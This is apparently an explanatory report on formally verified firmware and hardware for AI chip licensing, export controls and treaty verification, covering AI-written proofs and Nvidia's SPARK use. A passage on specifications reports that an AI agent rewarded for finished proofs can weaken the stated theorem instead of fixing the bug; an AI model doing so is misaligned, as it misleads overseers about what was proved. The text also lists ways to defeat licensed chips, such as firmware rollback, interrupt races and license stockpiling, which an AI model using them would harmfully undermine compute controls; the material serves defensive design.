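# Formally verified components in AI chip controls and treaty verification

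## What is to be proved, and who has to believe it

Formal verification uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program or chip design meets a written specification in every case the model covers. Compute governance means making rules about AI, or checking compliance with them, through the chips and data centers that AI needs. Both are relevant to proposals to build mechanisms into AI chips that show where the chips are or limit what they compute. These mechanisms depend on their code and hardware working correctly, and some of the people who would have to rely on them have good reason to distrust whoever built them.

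Accelerators, the chips used for AI computation, such as data-center GPUs, are unusually convenient to regulate. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons: officials can detect them, deny them to particular buyers, count them, and trace them to a few suppliers. Data, algorithms and trained models are far easier to copy and share. Large models also need many accelerators, for both training and everyday use. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the world's stock in January 2026 was equivalent to more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and drew over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses. The count covered only chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Nvidia's chips make up most of the total, according to *Methodology*, by the research group Epoch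 AI. Epoch AI also found that ownership is concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding 71% at the end of 2025.

This section considers two uses of formally verified components. The first is enforcing export controls. In October 2022 the United States prohibited the sale to Chinese organizations of the chips most relevant to AI, and it updated the rules a year later, but a rule about sales does not show where a chip goes afterwards. The second is checking an agreement between states that distrust each other. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) write that states will not restrict themselves without assurance that their competitors are doing the same, that open inspection would reveal secrets, and that there is no third party all the major powers would trust. They propose putting a sealed compliance processor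 (flexHEG) next to the accelerator to take the place of a third party.

Under an export control, the government that wrote the rule has to trust the mechanism, and it can send engineers to the manufacturer. Under an agreement between the United States and China, the Chinese government would have to trust a mechanism in American chips, and the US government would have to trust one in Chinese chips.

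### The parts of a mechanism

Firmware is low-level code that runs on processors inside a device and controls it, including whether it starts at all. The root of trust is the small part of a chip that holds its keys and checks all other code before it runs. Secure boot is a start-up procedure in which the manufacturer signs the firmware with a private key and the chip runs each piece of code only if its signature is valid. Old firmware with a known security flaw still has a valid signature, so chips also need rollback protection, a counter that can only go up and sets the lowest version number the chip will accept. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, concluded from Nvidia's public documentation that the H100 has both secure boot and rollback protection.

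In remote attestation, a device uses its own private key to sign a statement about which code it is running, which someone elsewhere can check. The manufacturer keeps the list of matching public keys, so whoever receives the statement is trusting that list as well as the chip.

Physical protection comes in two kinds. A tamper-evident device shows that it has been opened, which helps only if someone later inspects it. A tamper-responsive device erases its keys or disables itself when it is opened. Erasing a chip's signing key prevents it from producing credible reports about itself, but its arithmetic units may work as well as before. Petrie and colleagues therefore add an option to blow many microscopic fuses on the accelerator, which would leave it useless.

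### A chip that stops when its license runs out

Offline licensing serves both uses. A chip performs a fixed amount of computation and then stops until it receives a new license. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests it for exports to countries where theft or resale is likely, since a diverted chip would soon stop working. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes the same mechanism for a national regulator or treaty body, as a "controllable pause button" for AI development.

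In Petrie's firmware design, a license is a small file signed by the regulator, with three entries: an allowance of clock cycles, the identity of one chip, and a serial number. The chip checks that the signature is valid, that the license names this chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, and that the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for instance). It then records the serial number, adds the allowance to a meter and starts work. The meter drops by one each clock cycle, and the chip halts when the meter reaches zero. The example license grants 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, about a week for a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

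What should somebody prove about this chip? A reasonable first attempt is: *if the accelerator is enabled, the cycles since the last valid license do not exceed the limit.* Write *c* for the cycles since the last valid license, *m* for what is left on the meter and *L* for the limit, here the allowance that one license grants. The specification is then that, in every state the chip can reach,

enabled → *c* ≤ *L*

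where the arrow means "if … then". Testers would try many sequences of licenses, restarts and workloads. A proof covers all of them, by showing that a slightly stronger statement survives every possible event: whenever the accelerator is enabled, *m* + *c* = *L* and *m* is not negative. At power-on the accelerator is disabled, so there is nothing to show. A valid license, which the chip accepts only when the meter stands at zero, sets *m* to *L* and *c* to 0, and *L* + 0 = *L*. A cycle of work moves one unit from *m* to *c* and leaves the sum alone, and it happens only while *m* is above zero. An invalid license changes nothing. No other events exist in the model, so the statement holds after any number of them in any order, and because *m* is never negative, *c* never exceeds *L*.

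Attempting a proof is useful even when it fails. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie 2025) gives a four-line rule for a later, hardware version: the allowance starts at 0, rises by a set amount with each valid license, and falls by one with each authorized operation, and the logic stops whenever the allowance is 0. Read literally, this rule breaks the specification. If a license worth 1,000 cycles arrives while 400 remain, the chip can run for 1,400 cycles afterwards. A proof attempt would fail at that event, and the designers would have to either cap the meter or change the specification so that it limits total use to the total granted. The extra cycles should matter a lot to a treaty body that wants all chips to stop within a week, though they may not matter to a regulator who only wants stolen chips to stop working eventually.

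The specification also has a cruder gap, because a chip that never switches on satisfies it. The owner will want a second statement, that a chip with a valid license runs, and probably a third, that the mechanism does not leak the owner's data. Petrie's hardware design includes both among its security goals.

### From the policy to the device

Between the wish of a government and a working chip in a rack lie six steps, and something can go wrong at each.

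| Step | What has to match | Can a proof cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy wish to specification | "No large training runs without permission" becomes a statement about cycles and licenses | No. People have to read it and agree |
| Specification to code | The licensing firmware keeps to the limit | Yes |
| Code to compiled program | The machine instructions behave as the source code does | Yes |
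| Compiled program to chip design | The circuits carry out each instruction as its definition requires | Yes, for the digital logic |
| Chip design to manufactured chip | The factory made this design, with nothing added | No. Inspectors examine samples |
| Manufactured chip to sealed device | Nobody alters or disturbs the chip in use | No. Enclosures, sensors and inspections have to do it |

The first step is easy to underrate because the specification above counts cycles from when the chip accepts a license, which the regulator may have issued a year earlier. An owner who hoards licenses can therefore keep running chips long after the regulator stops issuing licenses, and every chip will still satisfy the specification. Petrie lists this stockpiling among the attacks and suggests that regulators ask for attestation that a chip has used its old licenses before they grant more.

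At the second step, the proof has to be about the real code rather than a simplified version. The argument above treats the meter as a whole number of any size, but a chip stores it in a fixed number of bits, which a large enough allowance could overflow. Engineers can also extend proofs to the compiler and the processor. A formally verified compiler for the C language exists, as do proofs about processors. lowRISC, an organization for open chip designs, announced one in February 2025 for CHERIoT-Ibex, a processor core that Microsoft created. In Design & Reuse's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex*, Peter Sewell of the University of Cambridge says the work links the formal specification of the instruction set to the detailed hardware design, and is evidence that full verification of such designs takes only "reasonable effort".

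Petrie's licensing circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, while an H100 has 80 billion. Proving such a small circuit correct looks feasible, but the proof would not show that every route through the chip passes through such a circuit. A cheater could look for a workload that uses only unguarded routes. To address this, Petrie proposes auditing the chip's whole physical layout.

The last two steps depend on physics and statistics. To catch a factory that adds a back door, Petrie would take apart and image a random sample of finished chips. If an insider alters 10,000 chips in a run of a million, a sample of 300 includes at least one altered chip with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. If the insider alters only 100 chips, the probability falls to about 3%. Once the chip is in use, an attacker can briefly lower its voltage or fire a laser at it so that a circuit skips a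 check. The proof is still valid, but it applies only to a circuit whose transistors work as designed, and the attack stops them from doing so.

### Evidence that does not depend on its author

A proof that covers only the middle of the chain is still useful, mainly because of who can check it. A manufacturer's test report convinces only readers who trust the manufacturer, but anyone who has the files of a machine-checked proof can rerun the checker on their own computer, without knowing or trusting the author. This also applies when the author is an AI. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it does little harm if a language model produces nonsense proofs, because the checker rejects them. Help from AI matters because proofs take people so much work to write. Proving the small operating-system kernel seL4 correct took 20 person-years.

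In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. AI had written the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Nobody needed to read every line to check it. Within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled the code and reproduced the same raw proof file, and several checkers written in different programming languages had accepted it. Sutherland (2026) logged a run time of just under 28 minutes for one of these checkers in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

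A person still has to judge two things, the first of which is the specification. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, classes unreviewed AI-written proofs with malicious ones and warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the intended statement. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero. The post also found that, of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case in this respect because experts had already vetted its statement. Chip licensing has no such stock of vetted statements. If a specification defines "enabled" as one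 bit in a register, but the arithmetic units can run whatever the value of that bit, the proof will pass every checker and the chip will still run without a license.

The other is the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a proof to apply to the real device, including the model, the proof checker, the tools, the hardware and the cryptography. Checkers can accept invalid proofs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in arithmetic, and it was accepted by both Lean and a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent checker. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traced this to two unrelated bugs, one in each program. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, was sceptical about independent checkers because he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main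 checker missed. That is a fair account of the past, but nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, and an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

Lean's developers responded with checkers that are themselves formally verified. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the proofs of these checkers still assume that set theory is consistent and that the compiler and runtime that turn the checker into a working program behave correctly. Lean had 36 checkers by December, according to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). A suspicious state could write its own and keep it private, so that nobody could design a false proof to get past it.

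A rival cannot rerun any of this without the firmware's source code, the specification and the proof. Petrie found public documentation of AI chips' security features "quite limited". For this reason, Petrie and colleagues would make their whole design open source.

### Who might cheat, and whether it is enough to notice

A smuggler wants to resell working chips, so the attacks that matter are cheap ones that work on thousands of chips. A method that needs a skilled technician and a day per chip may not be worthwhile. A company is a harder opponent because it may own its chips lawfully, hold valid licenses and have engineers who know the hardware well. Petrie considers the main threat to be a secret, non-state project that has a billion dollars and wants to unlock chips at scale. Petrie's goal is to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. A state with physical possession of the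 chips is the hardest case. It doesn't have to hide the attempt, may have helped design or make the chips, and may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

The chip's owner has adversaries too. The license issuer could withhold licenses in a dispute, and anyone who holds the signing keys could install firmware that spies on the owner. A state asked to run its data centers on such chips will want proofs about these dangers at least as much as its rival wants proofs about the limit.

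Whether a mechanism should detect a breach or prevent one depends on the opponent. Tamper evidence is worth little against a smuggler, because no inspector will ever see the chip. The mechanism has to stop the chip unaided, so licensing works as a dead man's switch. A regulator can't reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place, but it can withhold the next license. Between states, detection may be enough if it comes early and the other side can respond. It is less useful against a state strong enough to withstand the response. Petrie and colleagues want optional automatic enforcement for that case, and for terrorists who do not fear punishment, though this requires much more of the enclosure than detection does.

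### Four questions

When a government or company announces that a chip mechanism is formally verified, the first question is which statement was proved and which step between policy and device it covers. The second is what the proof assumes, from the width of a counter to the honesty of a factory. The third is who can check the proof, because if only the manufacturer can run it, a rival still has to take the manufacturer's word.

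The fourth is what a cheater would do instead. Petrie's list of attacks on the licensed chip includes loading older signed firmware that has no licensing in it, restoring the chip's memory to a state from before it used a license, interfering with the wires that carry the cycle count, stealing the regulator's private key, and bribing someone at the manufacturer to sign modified firmware. A proof about the licensing code would rule out none of these unless its specification and model also covered the boot process, the memory, the meter and the keys.

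## Proofs written by AI: from seL4 to 123 open-source libraries

For decades, almost nobody proved software correct, mainly because it took too much work. The usual example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system, reduced to what programs need to share a processor and memory without interfering with each other. It has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its proof took 20 person-years and is roughly 200,000 lines long. On average, each specialist verified about 435 lines of C per year.

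The seL4 proof gives a very strong guarantee called functional correctness, which means that the C code does only what its specification allows, whatever the input. The proof connects three layers. The top layer is an abstract description of what each kernel operation should do, which *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts at about 3,000 lines. The middle layer describes in more detail how the kernel does it, and the bottom layer is the C code. For each neighboring pair, the proof shows that the upper layer permits everything the lower one can do. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the boot code and the hardware were correct.

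DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested formally verified software against real attackers in the 2010s. In its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS), engineers put seL4 on the mission computer of Boeing's Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter, and ran older, unverified software in separate compartments on top of it. A red team, whose job was to break in, started with control of the compartment that ran the camera. It could crash that compartment but could not break out and interfere with the flight. This is an encouraging precedent for chip governance because the engineers had to verify only the critical code and the kernel that kept the compartments apart. However, the red team attacked through software, and a state that owns a data center could also physically attack a chip's circuits.

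### Models that write proof steps

The seL4 project contains around 20,000 theorems, many of them small. He and colleagues give one as an example. A capability in seL4 is a token that entitles a program to use some resource, such as a region of memory, and the theorem is about an operation that swaps two of them. It has the form

{*P*} *C* {*Q*}

which means that if *P* is true before the program *C* runs, *Q* is true afterwards. Here *C* is the swap. *Q* is the statement that the kernel's memory contains no dangling pointers (addresses of things that no longer exist), and *P* is the same statement plus the condition that both capabilities are valid. A human expert needed three short steps: expand the swap into its individual writes, apply existing theorems about such writes until no goal remains, and close the proof. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, leading models of late 2025, both failed. Their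 attempts began plausibly but misused a tool specific to seL4 or cited theorems that do not exist.

The best published result with GPT-4 was a 27% success rate on 340 selected seL4 theorems. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Zhejiang University and a Chinese national laboratory for information security reported a higher rate with AutoReal-Prover, a model of only 7 billion parameters. They trained it on about 200,000 explanations of single steps in existing seL4 proofs, leaving out the theorems they meant to test it on. The model receives a theorem and the definitions around it, then writes a whole proof at once, with a reason for each step. Isabelle, the proof assistant that seL4 uses, accepted its proofs for 51.67% of 660 theorems. The model is open source and small enough for an organization to run on its own machines, so neither side of an agreement between rivals would have to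 send its firmware to the other side's AI companies to get proofs about it.

The system published by He and colleagues in July 2026 searches for a proof step by step instead of generating it all at once. A small fine-tuned model suggests several next steps, and Isabelle tries each of them. Simple rules repair steps that fail, and other tools look for counterexamples to the remaining goals so that the search doesn't spend time on false ones. The search then continues from the most promising state. If it gets stuck, the system calls Sledgehammer, an older automatic prover. The system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in its seL4 benchmark, a different set from the 660 above.

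Success rates of this kind overstate how much of the work is done, because easy theorems count as much as hard ones. In one earlier seL4 benchmark, nearly 40% of the theorems had one-line proofs. A better measure is how much labor the tool saves, and He and colleagues report that experts using their system spent 79.8% less effort writing proofs. That saving would not apply to all of seL4's 20 person-years, because the system starts from theorems that people have already stated. If it did, about four person-years would remain.

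### Fuzz tests turned into theorems

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, reported a much larger project on software that people already use but nobody had designed with proof in mind. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, the company's AI model, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

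All of the libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software by fuzzing. A fuzz test is a small program that takes any string of bytes, passes it to one entry point of a library, and crashes if something goes wrong. A fuzzer runs it over and over on inputs that it makes up. The test therefore already contains a rough idea of correct behavior, namely that no input should cause a crash. Anthropic and Theorem turned this idea into a theorem about each test program:

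for every input *x*: size of *x* < 64 MB → the program exits normally on *x*

Exiting normally rules out crashes, failed assertions and memory-safety errors, such as a write beyond the end of a buffer. The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

A proof can cover every possible input because it reasons about the instructions instead of trying the inputs. Suppose a loop copies a name from a file into a 256-byte buffer, with positions numbered 0 to 255. The prover has to show that the position is below 256 at every write, for a name of any length. If a mistake lets the loop reach position 256, the proof fails at that write. A fuzzer finds this bug easily, but has much more trouble with one that appears only when a four-byte field holds one specific value, which purely random bytes hit once in about 4.3 billion tries. Modern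 fuzzers do better than chance by keeping inputs that reach new code, but they still test only a sample of the possible inputs.

Claude wrote the proofs in the language of Rocq, another proof assistant, and Rocq's small core program, its kernel, checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work covered 239 entry points in total and took a few weeks. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, as Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) also reports. The proof for a program of 18,000 instructions had about 600,000 lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). This is around 33 lines per instruction, whereas seL4 needed about 23 per line of C, and a line of C usually becomes several instructions. The AI's proofs are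 thus far longer relative to the code than the human ones, though that hardly matters when no person has to read them.

The theorems are about compiled code for RISC-V, an open instruction set that anyone may build processors to run. Because each proof starts from the machine instructions, a compiler bug cannot invalidate it. In the chain from policy to device, a single proof therefore covers both the code and its compilation.

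Some of the theorems were false at first because the libraries had bugs. OpenNET reports that the work found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Claude patched the bugs and continued the proofs. Those proofs apply only to the patched versions, and older versions still have the bugs. Anthropic has published the proofs for programs that needed no changes, the specifications for those it could not prove, and previously unpublished parts of the trusted base, and has invited others to check them.

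### The price in tokens

Anthropic gave figures for the computing used in another very large proof, a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. It says that dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days and used about six billion output tokens, the word fragments in which language models write. That is roughly 460 tokens for each line of the finished proof, including those used in failed attempts. Managing the project had become harder than finding the next step. In the early attempts, the agents could prove individual theorems, but they lost track of the project and stopped working together. They succeeded after the researchers gave them a shared map of which theorems depended on which.

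These two figures allow a crude estimate for governance firmware. A controller program of 10,000 instructions would need about 330,000 lines of proof at the ratio OpenNET reported, and about 150 million tokens at the rate of the Fermat proof. The estimate mixes two proof languages and two kinds of theorem, and could easily be too low by a factor of ten. Even then, the proof would take a quarter of the tokens that Fermat's did, so a government that wants chip firmware proved is unlikely to find writing the proofs too expensive. Individuals can afford small projects too. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* put the price of a useful coding agent at about $20 a month, and of the best at perhaps $100.

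Kleppmann adds that AI raises the demand for proofs as well as the supply, because someone has to check the code AI writes, and he would rather rely on a proof than on a human reviewer. The same would apply to AI-written chip firmware.

### What "no crash" leaves out

People mean very different things by "formally verified". Keles (2026) complains about this in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, though he is optimistic about the method itself. For seL4, it means that the code meets a full specification, while for most of the 123 libraries it means that certain test programs do not crash. A decompression library that returned an empty file for every input would pass if the test did not check the output.

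The theorems also hold only under narrow conditions. Each one is about a single-threaded program, so nothing else changes its memory while it runs. The program is statically linked, so all the library code it needs is in one file. It runs as a process under a model of Linux, on a model of a RISC-V processor, with a fixed memory budget. The theorems cover only the chosen entry points, and a library may have other functions that no test calls. OpenNET lists multithreading, dynamic linking and misbehaving hardware among the risks that the theorems don't cover.

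The project proved more than the absence of crashes for two other programs. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to RFC 1950, the public standard for that format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows the behavior of CPython, the standard version. CPython has no mathematical definition, so the proof had to rely on a written account of its behavior. The researchers also ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both interpreters, and the results agreed in 99.95% of cases. Testing was needed to find the differences in the other 0.05%, around 850 programs, which were known edge cases.

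### Ordinary processors, and a program with secrets

Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, not RISC-V, and Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, treats this as the gap to fill. In mid-September 2026, Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 began building a model of x86 programs under Linux, with AI models doing much of the work under the guidance of human experts. By the end of October, they had published a proof in Lean that covers a program's run from the moment Linux starts it until it exits.

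The x86 version is much harder. Before a program's own code begins, glibc, the usual C library on Linux, runs a long start-up that includes comparing pieces of text. On the processor that Zellic chose, glibc does this comparison with 316 instructions of hand-tuned assembly containing 45 jumps. The simpler C library that Anthropic and Theorem used does the same job on RISC-V with 14 instructions and 4 jumps. Zellic's theorem holds only if the processor matches the one in the company's test machine, Linux does not refuse requests for memory, and nothing outside interferes with the process. The theorem would still hold if the program crashed during start-up, as long as it did nothing forbidden first.

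The designer of a compliance processor can make verification easier by choosing RISC-V, a simple C library or none, and a single-threaded program, whereas someone who wants to verify a web server has to work with existing x86 machines. CHERIoT-Ibex, the core for which lowRISC announced a hardware proof, is a RISC-V design. A proof that the firmware is correct given the instruction set, and another that the core implements the instruction set, would together reach from the specification down to the digital logic, provided that both proofs use the same formal definition of the instructions or someone proves that their two definitions agree.

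Governance firmware has to guard signing keys, but neither project proved that a program keeps a secret. The closest result so far is Google's. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) reports proofs about libsignal, the code behind the encrypted messenger Signal, at the level of machine instructions for ARM processors. The properties proved include authentication (messages come from the person they seem to come from) and forward secrecy (a thief who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages). AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean in four weeks.

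A chip that checks signed licenses and signs reports about itself needs similar guarantees, so this work is more applicable than the no-crash proofs, but its limits apply too. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the researchers verified a small test program linked to libsignal, assumed that the basic cryptographic operations are secure, and left out key generation. In a governance chip, key generation is one of the first places to look for a back door. Even with flawless signing code, a manufacturer could guess every key if its random number generator produced only a million different ones.

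### From Linux processes to firmware

Some governance firmware operates under conditions very close to a fuzz test. The licensed chip from the previous section reads a license file supplied by its owner, who may be the adversary. If the code that reads the file can overflow a buffer, the owner may be able to take over the processor with a malformed license, without forging a signature. A no-crash theorem for this code would rule out that attack, and a license is far smaller than 64 MB. The theorem would not show that the chip rejects bad licenses, because firmware that accepts every license could also satisfy it.

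Interrupts are harder to verify. An interrupt is a signal from a device that makes the processor pause its current work, run a short routine and then resume. Suppose firmware keeps the license meter, which has 400 cycles left. The main program reads 400 and subtracts 100 for completed work. Before it can write back 300, an interrupt arrives to record another 50 cycles of work, and its routine also reads 400 and writes 350. The main program then resumes and writes 300. The meter should be at 250, so the owner has gained 50 cycles, and an owner who can trigger interrupts at will can repeat this. Both routines are correct on their own, and a proof for a single-threaded process would miss the error because in its model nothing happens between two instructions. Designers can avoid much of the problem by disabling interrupts during such updates, as seL4 does for most of its work, but proving that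 this is enough requires a model that includes interrupts.

Firmware also controls hardware directly through device registers, which a program accesses like memory but which behave differently. Reading a clock register twice gives two different values, and writing to a fuse register may permanently change the chip. An ordinary Linux process leaves all this to the operating system, so the models in these projects cover little of it. Somebody has to write a model of each device, usually from the manufacturer's manual, and a proof about the firmware is only as good as that model. For example, the manual may describe a cycle counter that cannot go backwards, when the real counter restarts at zero after a power cut. A proof that relies on this description would not apply to the real chip.

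Timing is missing from the usual models altogether. They define what an instruction does but not how long it takes. An attacker who measures how long a chip takes to sign messages can sometimes work out the key. To exclude this, one has to prove a statement about pairs of runs:

for all keys *k* and *k*′ and every input *x*: time(*k*, *x*) = time(*k*′, *x*)

The no-crash theorem covers one run at a time, so it doesn't rule out timing differences between runs. Proofs of equal timing exist for cryptographic code, but they usually establish a simpler property, that the program takes the same path and accesses the same memory addresses whatever the key. They also depend on the processor, since an instruction whose duration varies with its data would make the timing unequal even if the program is faultless.

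Firmware can still be verified. The device models and interrupt rules for a small controller are short, and one team can write them once and reuse them for every later version of the code. But a rival would have to study these models and rules, and 180 million lines of AI-written proof would not make them any more trustworthy.

### Why an untrusted AI may write the proof but not the specification

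*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and models. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells help with specifications and models, but their evidence is good. In one benchmark, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of etcd, a database whose servers use a protocol called Raft to agree on their data. Claude essentially reproduced the description of Raft in the appendix of the original paper, which passed every automatic check but had little to do with etcd. Across leading models, such descriptions scored near 100% for syntax but around 46% for agreement with the real code. Similarly, a model asked to specify a particular accelerator's secure boot could produce a good description of secure boot in general.

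Another of their examples shows how a single symbol can make a specification wrong. Researchers gave an AI system a deliberately false step, that if 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>*x*+2</sup> = 51 (the right answer is 45). The system translated it into Lean and declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, and anything follows from an impossible condition, so the false step became a provable theorem. A license specification could contain the same error. If serial numbers are natural numbers, and the specification defines a reused license as one with a serial number below zero, then "the chip never accepts a reused license" is true of every chip, whatever licenses it accepts.

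The checker rejects a bad proof whoever wrote it, but no such test exists for whether the statement matches what people want. That test would need a machine-readable description of what they want, which would itself be a specification that could be wrong. An AI that writes both the statement and the proof can also make its task easier by weakening the statement. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for finished proofs has an incentive to do this instead of finding the bug. Using a second AI as reviewer helps only partly. In one study they cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.

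People have to read the specification, so its length matters. The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and definitions of ARM machine code. This is only 0.4% of the proof, but three times as long as the seL4 kernel. Leip argues that much of the trusted text needs checking only once, because the model of a processor serves every program that runs on it. That seems right, and it is a reason for governance bodies to settle on one processor early and let many experts from several countries examine its model.

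Verifying the binary also keeps the trusted text shorter, because code that runs beneath a verified program has to be trusted unless the proof covers it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib and finding a buffer overflow in the runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. A proof about the complete machine code would have had to cover the runtime too.

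One way to test a specification without trusting its author is to break the program on purpose. The Signal researchers put two historical bugs back into their test programs and proved that each violated a security theorem. If a buggy version had still satisfied all the theorems, the specification would have been too weak. For the licensed chip, one could remove the serial-number check or let the meter overflow, and see whether the proof still succeeds. Another test is to prove that the conditions can be met, for instance that some sequence of events leads to an enabled chip with a valid license. This catches the trick with the impossible condition. Comparing the model with the real device on millions of random inputs, as the Python team did, tests the other half of the trusted text.

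Because AI has reduced the labor of writing proofs, two governments that do not trust each other's specification could each write their own, in private if they like, and demand a proof that the same firmware meets both. This would have been impractical when each proof took 20 person-years. Any AI could write the proofs, including the other side's. If the two specifications contradict each other, no firmware can satisfy both, and the negotiators will find out before anyone makes a chip. The governments would still have to agree on one model of the processor and its devices.

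## Verified firmware in Nvidia's GPUs and in open security chips

Some of the chips that governments want to control already contain formally verified firmware. Nvidia has been formally verifying parts of its firmware since 2019 to reduce security flaws and reassure customers, which is easier than convincing a rival government.

### The small processors inside a GPU

Besides the cores that do the arithmetic, a GPU contains small processors that start it up, manage its power and control access to its memory. Nvidia used to build these to its own design, Falcon. In 2016 it began to replace them with processors based on RISC-V, the open instruction set that Anthropic and Theorem also chose for their library proofs. According to RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025), a typical Nvidia chipset has 10 to 40 RISC-V cores. They run more than 30 control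 applications on one shared software stack, so a proof about the shared code would apply to a very large number of devices.

One of these processors, the GPU system processor (GSP), takes requests from the host computer and carries them out inside the GPU. It has full access to the GPU, so whoever controls its firmware could probably bypass a limit on computation that other firmware enforces.

On Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and the later Blackwell GPUs, a separate Foundation Security Processor (FSP) is the root of trust. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the FSP starts running from read-only memory as soon as the GPU has power. Once it is ready, the driver on the host computer sends it a message with the location of the next piece of firmware, a hash (a short fingerprint of the file), a public key and a signature. The FSP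 checks the signature and starts that firmware, which then authenticates and starts the GSP's firmware.

A specification for this step has to say that the FSP starts firmware only if the signature is valid under the key in the message and the key is Nvidia's. The chip presumably checks the key against a value stored in the hardware. The requirement that the key be Nvidia's would be easy to leave out, and without it an attacker could sign their own firmware and send their own key with it.

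The FSP also lets software change settings without a firmware update, including the confidential computing mode and the configuration of NVLink, which connects GPUs to each other. A proof about governance firmware would have to hold for every combination of settings, or the chip would have to report its settings along with its code.

### From C to SPARK

Nvidia used to write most of its critical firmware in C and C++. In late 2018 its security team proposed to stop using C and tried SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada that is designed for proof. SPARK programmers attach contracts to their procedures. Suppose a procedure in the licensed chip subtracts *u* cycles of work from the meter *m*, and call the new value *m*′. Its contract could be

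before: *u* ≤ *m*  after: *m*′ = *m* − *u*

The SPARK tool tries to prove that every caller meets the first condition and that the procedure always achieves the second. It also tries to prove the absence of run-time errors, such as a number going out of range or a write beyond the end of an array. Like the property proved by the no-crash theorems, this is much weaker, because a procedure that never changes the meter also has it.

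AdaCore's *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development* is the fullest public account of Nvidia's use of SPARK. AdaCore sells the SPARK tools, so this is marketing, but it quotes Nvidia's engineers by name and their claims are fairly specific. In three months, a small team converted nearly all the code of two programs from C to SPARK. One of the programs was a root of trust for several other security processors. By mid-2022, Nvidia had more than 50 developers trained in SPARK and was shipping many products with SPARK components. These included parts of the boot ROM (the read-only code that runs first) and checks that the GPU's firmware image is authentic. The compiled SPARK code was almost identical to the compiled C code and ran no slower.

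For most of these components, the engineers claim only that the code has no run-time errors. James Xu, who manages GPU software security at Nvidia, estimated that this rules out about 70% of common catalogued vulnerabilities. Cameron Buschardt, who designs an embedded operating system there, wanted proof of functional correctness for only the critical parts of the code, meaning that those parts do exactly what the corresponding parts of a model do.

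In 2025, Nvidia's proofs still covered only selected modules. AdaCore's *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025) explains that SPARK code can call routines written in C or assembly. The SPARK tool proves that the SPARK code makes each call correctly, but programmers have to test whether the routine itself meets its contract. In firmware, these routines often access the hardware. If one of them misreads a counter, the proofs of the surrounding SPARK code still pass.

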